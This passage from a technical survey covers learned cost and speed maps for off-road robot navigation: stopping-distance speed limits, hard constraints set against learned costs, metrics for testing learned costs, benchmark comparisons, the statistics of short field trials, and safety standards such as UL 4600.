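| 10 m | 4 m/s² | 1.0 s | 5.8 m/s |

Doubling the visible distance raises the speed limit by only about half. The calculation should use the weakest braking expected on the surface, since wet grass or snow can easily halve the braking rate. The delay before braking includes computing time. Triest and colleagues updated their map about five times a second in the 2026 trial, so a new obstacle could take 0.2 seconds to appear in it.

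Only cells that the sensors have observed to be free should count towards $d$. An inpainting network may predict that the trail continues behind a crest. The robot can use that prediction to choose a route, but not to justify a higher speed. The rule also assumes that nothing is moving towards the robot. On a single-track road, an oncoming vehicle also needs room to stop. If each can use only half of the visible 10 metres, neither should exceed 4.6 metres per second.

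### A speed limit taken from the expert

The stopping rule depends on visibility, not on how rough the ground is. TravSUITE's speed map sets a limit for the ground itself. Training moves each cell's predicted speed distribution towards the speed at which the expert crossed it. A planned path that exceeds a cell's limit receives the near-infinite penalty mentioned in the first section.

Triest and colleagues describe the map as showing the highest safe speed, but the recordings contain only the speeds people chose. If a driver crossed a meadow at 4 metres per second, that speed was fine for her vehicle, but 7 might have been fine too. She may also have driven faster than the robot should, because she could see over bushes that block its sensors.

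In the trial, Triest and colleagues used the mean of the predicted speeds because the conditions were difficult. The zero targets for some unvisited cells lower this mean. Suppose drivers always cross a certain kind of ground at 6 metres per second, and the zero targets carry a tenth as much weight as those speeds. If the loss compares cumulative distributions, the best prediction assigns a probability of 1/11 to zero and 10/11 to 6 metres per second. The mean is then about 5.5, while the median is still 6.

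Sudden changes in the predicted speed limit also slow the vehicle. The vehicle can't brake instantly, so one cell with a low limit forces it to slow down well before it gets there. Triest and colleagues think this is why the version without inpainting, whose speed predictions fluctuated more, was the slowest in their trial.

A robot can take one speed limit from the learned map, which accounts for ruts and bumps, and another from the stopping rule, which accounts for whatever the robot can't see. It can then drive at the lower of the two.

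### Dividing the work between cost and limit

A hard limit suits a danger that no shorter route would justify and that the robot can detect or calculate reliably. One example is tipping over in a turn. A vehicle limited to a lateral acceleration of 3 metres per second squared can take a bend with a radius of 5.2 metres at up to 3.9 metres per second, and this speed limit can be calculated without demonstrations. Another example is hitting a wall that the lidar has measured many times. Tall grass meets neither condition, so the planner should use its learned cost instead.

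A wrong hard limit does more harm than an error in the learned cost. If a collision check blocks everything higher than 30 centimetres, the robot cannot cross taller grass, even if grass has a low learned cost. Engineers can reduce such false blocks by requiring more evidence for a hard limit, such as a height confirmed by many readings or a class that the network predicts with high confidence. Cells with weaker evidence keep their learned cost, and the stopping rule gives the robot time to check them again from closer up.

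Separating the collision check from the learned cost also affects training. If the planner uses the check during training, neither its path nor the expert's enters blocked cells, so the learned cost of walls is arbitrary, and the planner can't rely on it when the check misses a wall. Training without the check can at least make the learned cost higher at walls, as in CRESTE, which kept a separate module for avoiding obstacles.

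### When no permitted path is left

Hard limits can rule out every path. Scobee and Sastry call a state empty if all its controls are forbidden. They also forbid any control that is certain to lead to an empty state, and repeat this until there are no more controls to forbid. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can't do this for the whole route, so it may enter a state from which every continuation breaks a limit. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) warns that even a small deviation from an expert's path can lead to such a state, because the expert may have been driving close to the limit.

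Ground vehicles can usually stop safely. If every plan ends with a full stop inside space the robot has seen to be free, the robot always has a permitted action. When the planner finds no new path, the vehicle carries out the braking part of the previous plan. This works as long as the brakes perform as assumed and nothing moves into the space. It would not work for a car on a motorway, where standing still is dangerous.

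To get out after stopping, the robot can reverse over ground it has already crossed, ask a route planner for another route, or call an operator. Triest and colleagues note that better backtracking and planning can address many of the interventions for lack of progress, but not those for collisions.

An engineer may also let the robot relax some limits in an order fixed in advance. At walking pace, for example, it could enter a cell blocked only because it contains something tall, but not one the map identifies as rock or a drop. TravSUITE's rule for lowering the CVaR level at low speed serves a similar purpose but changes only the terrain cost. If the collision check is separate, a vehicle that takes more risk in grass still won't drive into a wall it has detected.

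## Testing a learned cost

An engineer can test a learned cost in four stages, each more expensive than the last. The first checks how well the cost predicts the expert's moves in recordings not used in training. The second compares whole planned paths with the expert's. In the third, the robot drives itself on new maps in simulation, and in the fourth, it drives outdoors. A cost can do well at one stage and badly at the next, so an engineer who stops early may choose the wrong cost.

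### Predicting the expert's next move

Wang and colleagues score predictions in two ways. Accuracy is the share of recorded moves for which the expert took the control the model rated most probable. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log \pi(u^*)$ on new maps, where $\pi(u^*)$ is the probability the model gave the expert's control. Training reduces this same quantity. A value of 0.14 means the model typically gave the expert's control a probability of about 0.87. Guessing evenly among eight moves would give 2.08.

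Both scores are quick to compute, but they weight all moves equally. A predicted move into a wall counts as one error, and so does passing a puddle on a different side from the expert. Accuracy also penalises predictions that differ from the expert's move but are equally good. On an open grid, a robot can reach a goal ten cells to the right and five up by making five diagonal and five straight moves in any of 252 orders, and all the resulting paths are equally long. The order the expert takes depends on how its software breaks ties, not on cost.

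More seriously, the test returns the robot to the expert's path after every prediction, so it doesn't measure what the robot would do after a mistake.

### Distance from the expert's path

The modified Hausdorff distance (MHD) compares whole paths. Let the robot's path $A$ have points $a_1, \dots, a_{T_A}$ and the expert's path $E$ have points $e_1, \dots, e_{T_E}$. Then

$$\text{MHD}(A,E) = \max\left\{ \frac{1}{T_A}\sum_{t} d(a_t, E),\; \frac{1}{T_E}\sum_{t} d(e_t, A) \right\},$$

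where $d$ is the distance from a point to the nearest point of the other path. Both averages are needed. If the robot follows the expert exactly but stops after 10 metres of a straight 50-metre run, the first average is zero and the second is 16 metres.

MHD averages distances along a path, so it can hide short errors. For example, two planned paths might each be 50 metres long, with a point every half metre. If the first runs a metre to the side of the expert's path over equally good trail, its MHD is 1 metre. If the second matches the expert's path except at two points, where it swerves a metre into a ditch, its MHD is only 0.02 metres. MHD also doesn't measure speed or direction, so the expert's path driven backwards gets a perfect score. In the CARLA simulator, Wang and colleagues compared MHD only among successful runs, so a method that failed on the hard routes could still look close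 to the expert.

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* uses the discrete Fréchet distance instead. If a person walks one path and a dog the other, and neither may turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. It depends on the order of the points and equals the largest gap between matched points. The researchers planned four routes on each costmap and scored only the one closest to the human track, so that the score would not penalize a map for ranking another good route first. However, this overstates how well the robot would perform, because it would have no human track to help it choose among the routes.

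They also divided the average cost along the planned path by the average cost along the human one. A ratio near 1 suggests that the human route is nearly optimal under the map, and the learned map scored 0.93. A map made from a text prompt scored 0.23 because its planner found a low-cost shortcut over ground that people avoided. But a map with the same cost everywhere scores 1, so a ratio near 1 is weak evidence on its own that a map is good.

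### Four cost functions on the same maps

In 2020, Wang and colleagues found in their first experiment that ranking models by how well they predicted the expert's moves gave nearly the opposite order from ranking them by how many runs succeeded. They generated random obstacles on maps of 16 by 16 and 100 by 100 cells. Each lidar scan had 72 noisy beams. For the large maps, they trained the models on 970 maps, with ten demonstrations each from an expert that knew the full map. They measured predictions on another 122 maps, then ran each model once on each of 122 further maps. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision in at most twice as many steps as the shortest path.

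The experiment compared the baseline, DeepMaxEnt, with three models that used a learned occupancy map and the A* planner and differed only in their cost function. The first model used fixed costs of 1 for a free move and 100 for a blocked move, the second learned these two costs, and the third used a convolutional network. The first three columns of figures are for the large maps.

| Cost function | Expert's moves predicted | Difference from expert's path | Runs that succeeded | Success on small maps |
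|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMaxEnt | 93.7% | 6.528 | 31.1% | 90.9% |
| Two fixed prices | 42.2% | 2.876 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Two learned prices | 62.1% | 1.569 | 84.4% | 97.2% |
| Network over the map | 95.1% | 1.196 | 90.1% | 96.7% |

DeepMaxEnt correctly predicted more than twice as many of the expert's moves as the fixed costs did, yet it reached the goal in only 38 of 122 runs. At 93.7% accuracy, about six in every hundred moves are ones the expert would not have made. Most are harmless, but some take the robot to places the expert never visited, such as dead ends, and the training data contained no examples of getting out of them. DeepMaxEnt also has no memory. Once an obstacle is more than ten cells away, it no longer affects the costs, so the robot can back out of a dead end and turn straight into it again.

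Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the map, which they think represents occupancy better than a network applied directly to the scans. They do not separate collisions from runs that took too many steps, so it is unclear how many of the failures came from going in circles.

With fixed costs, the robot steers around every obstacle on its map and replans after each scan. A wrong guess about unseen ground adds some steps, but the success criterion allows many extra steps, so the robot's poor predictions of the expert's actions matter little here. Some of these errors are probably ties between equally good actions, and others occur where the expert used knowledge that the robot lacked.

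The task also suited the fixed costs. The maps contained only free and blocked cells, and the expert wanted only a short path without collisions, which costs of 1 and 100 describe almost perfectly. There was no preference for trail over grass to learn. The experiment therefore does not support using hand-written costs off road, where the hand-written cost near Pittsburgh did worse than the learned ones.

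The network predicted the expert's moves best, but it failed in 12 of 122 runs, while the model with fixed costs failed in none. If the two were equally reliable, a split that uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. Where safety matters, an engineer should first discard the models that collide or get stuck, and use closeness to the expert only to choose among the rest. Even after 122 runs without a failure, a model's true failure rate could be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence. The engineer could also keep the network and add a separate collision check, but this experiment did not include that combination.

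### Benchmarks for driving on roads

Research on road driving shows a similar conflict. Open-loop tests compare a planned trajectory with a recording, while closed-loop tests let the planner drive. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for planners tested both ways. Among seven planners, distance from the recorded path did not predict the closed-loop score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the correlation calculated from its table is −0.14. With seven planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

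*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes such disagreements partly to the recordings, in which other drivers never react to the planner, and partly to quirks of controllers and simulators, which affect only closed-loop results. It recommends testing on at least one benchmark of each kind.

NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, replaces distance with a score for each four-second plan:

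$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the planner avoids causing a collision, and DAC measures whether it stays on drivable ground. Failing either can reduce the score to zero. The rest of the score is a weighted average of time to collision, comfort and progress. Version 2 adds terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and direction of travel. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, has 220 short routes in CARLA with reactive traffic. For the eight planners with complete results, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks' scores was 0.90. Using only the progress term gave 0.83, and using only the collision term gave 0.45.

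All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, a range too narrow to reveal much correlation, so the results do not show that collisions matter less than progress. The closed-loop score is also a poor measure of safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each fault. Under one of the two protocols in use, the factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for driving too slowly, so two episodes of slow driving reduce the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

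SafeDrive, a cautious planner, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues blame the slow-driving penalty for the drop, but this explanation is doubtful because the scores they compared come from the protocol that reports speed separately. The choice of protocol matters in general, since Hydra-NeXt scored 66 under one and 74 under the other.

Neither benchmark includes mud or tall grass. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* provides 356 human tracks for open-loop testing of off-road costmaps on 20 sites kept out of training.

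### What a short field trial can prove

Suppose collisions happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per kilometre. The probability of none in $d$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda d}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{d} \approx \frac{3.0}{d}.$$

TravSUITE with CVaR drove its 1.4-kilometre course without a collision, while the version without CVaR hit two obstacles on the same course, a rate of 1.4 per kilometre. But the course is so short that the true collision rate with CVaR could be as high as 2.1 per kilometre, which is higher than the rate recorded without it.

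If one event occurs in a distance $d$, the 95% upper limit on the event rate $\lambda$ is the solution of $e^{-\lambda d}(1+\lambda d) = 0.05$, which gives $\lambda_{\max} \approx 4.7/d$. CRESTE needed one intervention in 1.9 kilometres, so its rate could be as high as 2.5 per kilometre, still far below PACER+G's 36 per kilometre. A short trial can reveal a large difference between two systems even though it can't show that either is safe. To show that collisions happen less than once per 100 kilometres, a robot would have to drive 300 kilometres without one.

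Interventions are often not independent. On the four routes that the Warthog robot drove both with and without the overhead map, it needed 2 interventions with the map and 14 without it. If all 16 were independent, two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven less than once in 200 trials. But eight of the 14 happened on one route, and a robot that returns to the same trap after each rescue can need several interventions for one mistake. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis, since events within a run affect each other. The robot did better with the overhead map on all four routes, but even if two systems were equally good, one would do better than the other on all four in one of every eight trials.

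Comparing success rates also takes many runs. According to *Physical AI* (2026), reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per system. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares a policy that succeeded in 15 of 18 trials with one that succeeded in 11 of 17, and estimates a probability of 0.11 that the second is actually better. Sequential tests, which stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, can reduce the number of trials by up to 32%, according to *Physical AI*.

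Simulation can replace some of the real driving. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. It also drives 20 courses both in simulation and for real, and succeeds on three fewer of them for real, a difference of 15 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 75% for its real success rate. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that one such method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when simulated and real results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated.

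### Operators, courses and rebuilt baselines

Interventions depend on the operator's judgement. Zhang and colleagues counted interventions for broken conventions and Triest and colleagues did not, so intervention rates from the two papers are not comparable. Even a rule to take over only before an imminent collision requires some judgement, and an operator who expects one version to fail may take over from it slightly sooner. Trials are fairer if the operator does not know which version is driving and the versions run in random order.

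A trial on a single course is also weak evidence of how a learned cost will perform on other terrain. Triest and colleagues held their trial at the site where they had made most of their recordings. The Warthog trial is a better test of unfamiliar ground because its two sites were new to the robot's map network.

Comparisons between methods depend on who implemented the competing method. Zhang and colleagues had to reimplement PACER and PIVOT because no code was public, and they added a coordinate input to ViNT, which normally takes a photograph of its goal. A year later, Triest and colleagues trained a baseline in the style of CRESTE, apparently without marked paths. It still came closer to the expert's path than TravSUITE on both test sets, with an MHD of 1.30 against 1.39 on the first and 1.38 against 1.40 on the second. The vehicle trial did not include this baseline, so it is unknown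 whether it would have driven better.

### Finding the part that failed

When a run fails, the fault may lie in the map, the cost or the planner. In simulation, the engineer can repeat the run with one part replaced at a time:

1. Replace the robot's map with the true one. If the run now succeeds, the map was the problem. Repeating the run with the truth revealed only in cells the sensors have reached shows whether the software misread its data or the trouble lay in hidden ground.
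2. Restore the robot's map and replace the learned cost with a hand-made one, such as 1 for free cells and 100 for blocked ones. Success points to the learned cost.
3. Restore the learned cost and use a more thorough planner, for example one that samples ten times as many paths or plans further ahead. Success points to the original planner.

To help with the third step, the engineer can add up the learned cost along a path known to be good and compare it with the total for the path the robot chose. If the good path has the lower total, the planner missed a better option. If it has the higher total, the planner worked correctly and the fault is in the cost or the map.

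The fixed costs in the 2020 experiment are an example of the second step. With a learned map and the same planner, they never failed on the large maps, so the network's 12 failures probably came from its learned cost. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Wang and colleagues trained a separate sensor model for each version. A stricter test would use one frozen map for both.

Parts trained together can also depend on each other's errors. If the learned map stores the probability of free space and the learned cost relies on that, as the misprinted formula of 2020 would require, substituting a correct occupancy map will make a working robot fail. Testing each replacement on successful runs as well can reveal this dependence. If two parts are faulty, no single replacement will help, and the engineer has to try replacing parts in pairs.

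On a real vehicle, the map built from the whole recording can substitute for the true map in the areas it covers. Errors can then also come from the controller. On the four shared routes, the Warthog's paths were 5.5% longer than a human operator's. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* attributes most of the extra distance to the vehicle drifting from its planned path and a smaller part to the costmap. Plotting the planned and driven paths together distinguishes the two causes.

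### New conditions and hidden ground

Held-out recordings usually come from the same seasons and sensors as the training data, so engineers have to create harder test conditions themselves. Wang and colleagues raised the lidar noise on the small maps to a standard deviation of half a cell, for a sensor with a range of only 2.5 cells. Performance fell as the noise grew, but they judged that the model still worked well.

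Comparing familiar sites with new ones is less straightforward because some sites are easier than others. CRESTE averaged 2.3 interventions per 100 metres at two sites from its training data and 1.5 at three new ones. Unfamiliar ground is unlikely to have helped, so the new sites were probably easier for it. Running the same route under two conditions avoids this problem. At the sixth site, Zhang and colleagues drove one route five times with each set of sensors, and CRESTE needed 0.76 interventions per 100 metres with lidar and 1.38 with a colour camera alone. They attribute the difference to glare in the camera images. This is plausible, but the runs varied too much for five of each to rule out chance.

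To test how the system handles unfamiliar objects, engineers can place pallets or traffic cones on a known trail and record which part of the system reacts. On one of its routes, the Warthog came across a sand heap that was missing from the overhead map. The short-range planner stopped the robot, and the route planner then marked the spot as high-cost and found a way round. The system as a whole passed this test, although the learned map had not identified the heap.

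Tests of hidden ground work best in pairs, one run with an obstacle behind a hedge and one without. An engineer can also use recorded data, deleting the lidar points behind a bush, recomputing the costs and comparing them with the costs from the full data. If a cost is low without the points and rises sharply when they return, the robot would have driven in without enough caution. Hidden ground caused trouble for the Warthog at a levee, where the embankment blocked its sensors' view of a flat corridor. Without the overhead map, it climbed the slope and came dangerously close to the water.

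The costmap also needs checking. An engineer can keep a list of terrain patches whose order by cost is known, such as trail, tall grass, rock and the edge of a ditch, and confirm after each round of training that the learned costs follow that order. Costs that jump between frames while the scene hardly changes also suggest a problem. Inspection showed that the overhead map was too cautious where grass turned into brush and along the edges of drainage channels. But a map can look right and still produce bad paths, as Ratliff and colleagues found in 2006 with costs fitted to a person's labels.

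### Safety cases and standards

Test driving alone can't establish that a vehicle rarely causes serious harm. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken decades or centuries to drive that far.

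*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a system-safety mailing list, objects that this calculation ignores everything known about a vehicle before it drives. Suppose an engineer thinks a robot collides, on average, either once per kilometre or once per 100 kilometres. If she considers the two equally likely, 1.4 kilometres without a collision raise her confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 80%. If design reviews and simulation had already made her 90% confident, the same drive raises it to 97%. The message adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, because the result depends heavily on her initial confidence.

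Safety standards also require more than mileage. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. ISO 21448 covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without any component breaking down, such as a learned cost that is too low for traffic cones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. None of the three sets a required MHD or success rate for a learned planner, so developers have to justify their own thresholds. Trial evidence also has to match the stated setting. The TravSUITE trial could provide some evidence for one snowy site at speeds up to about 7 metres per second, but a summer forest would need a separate trial.
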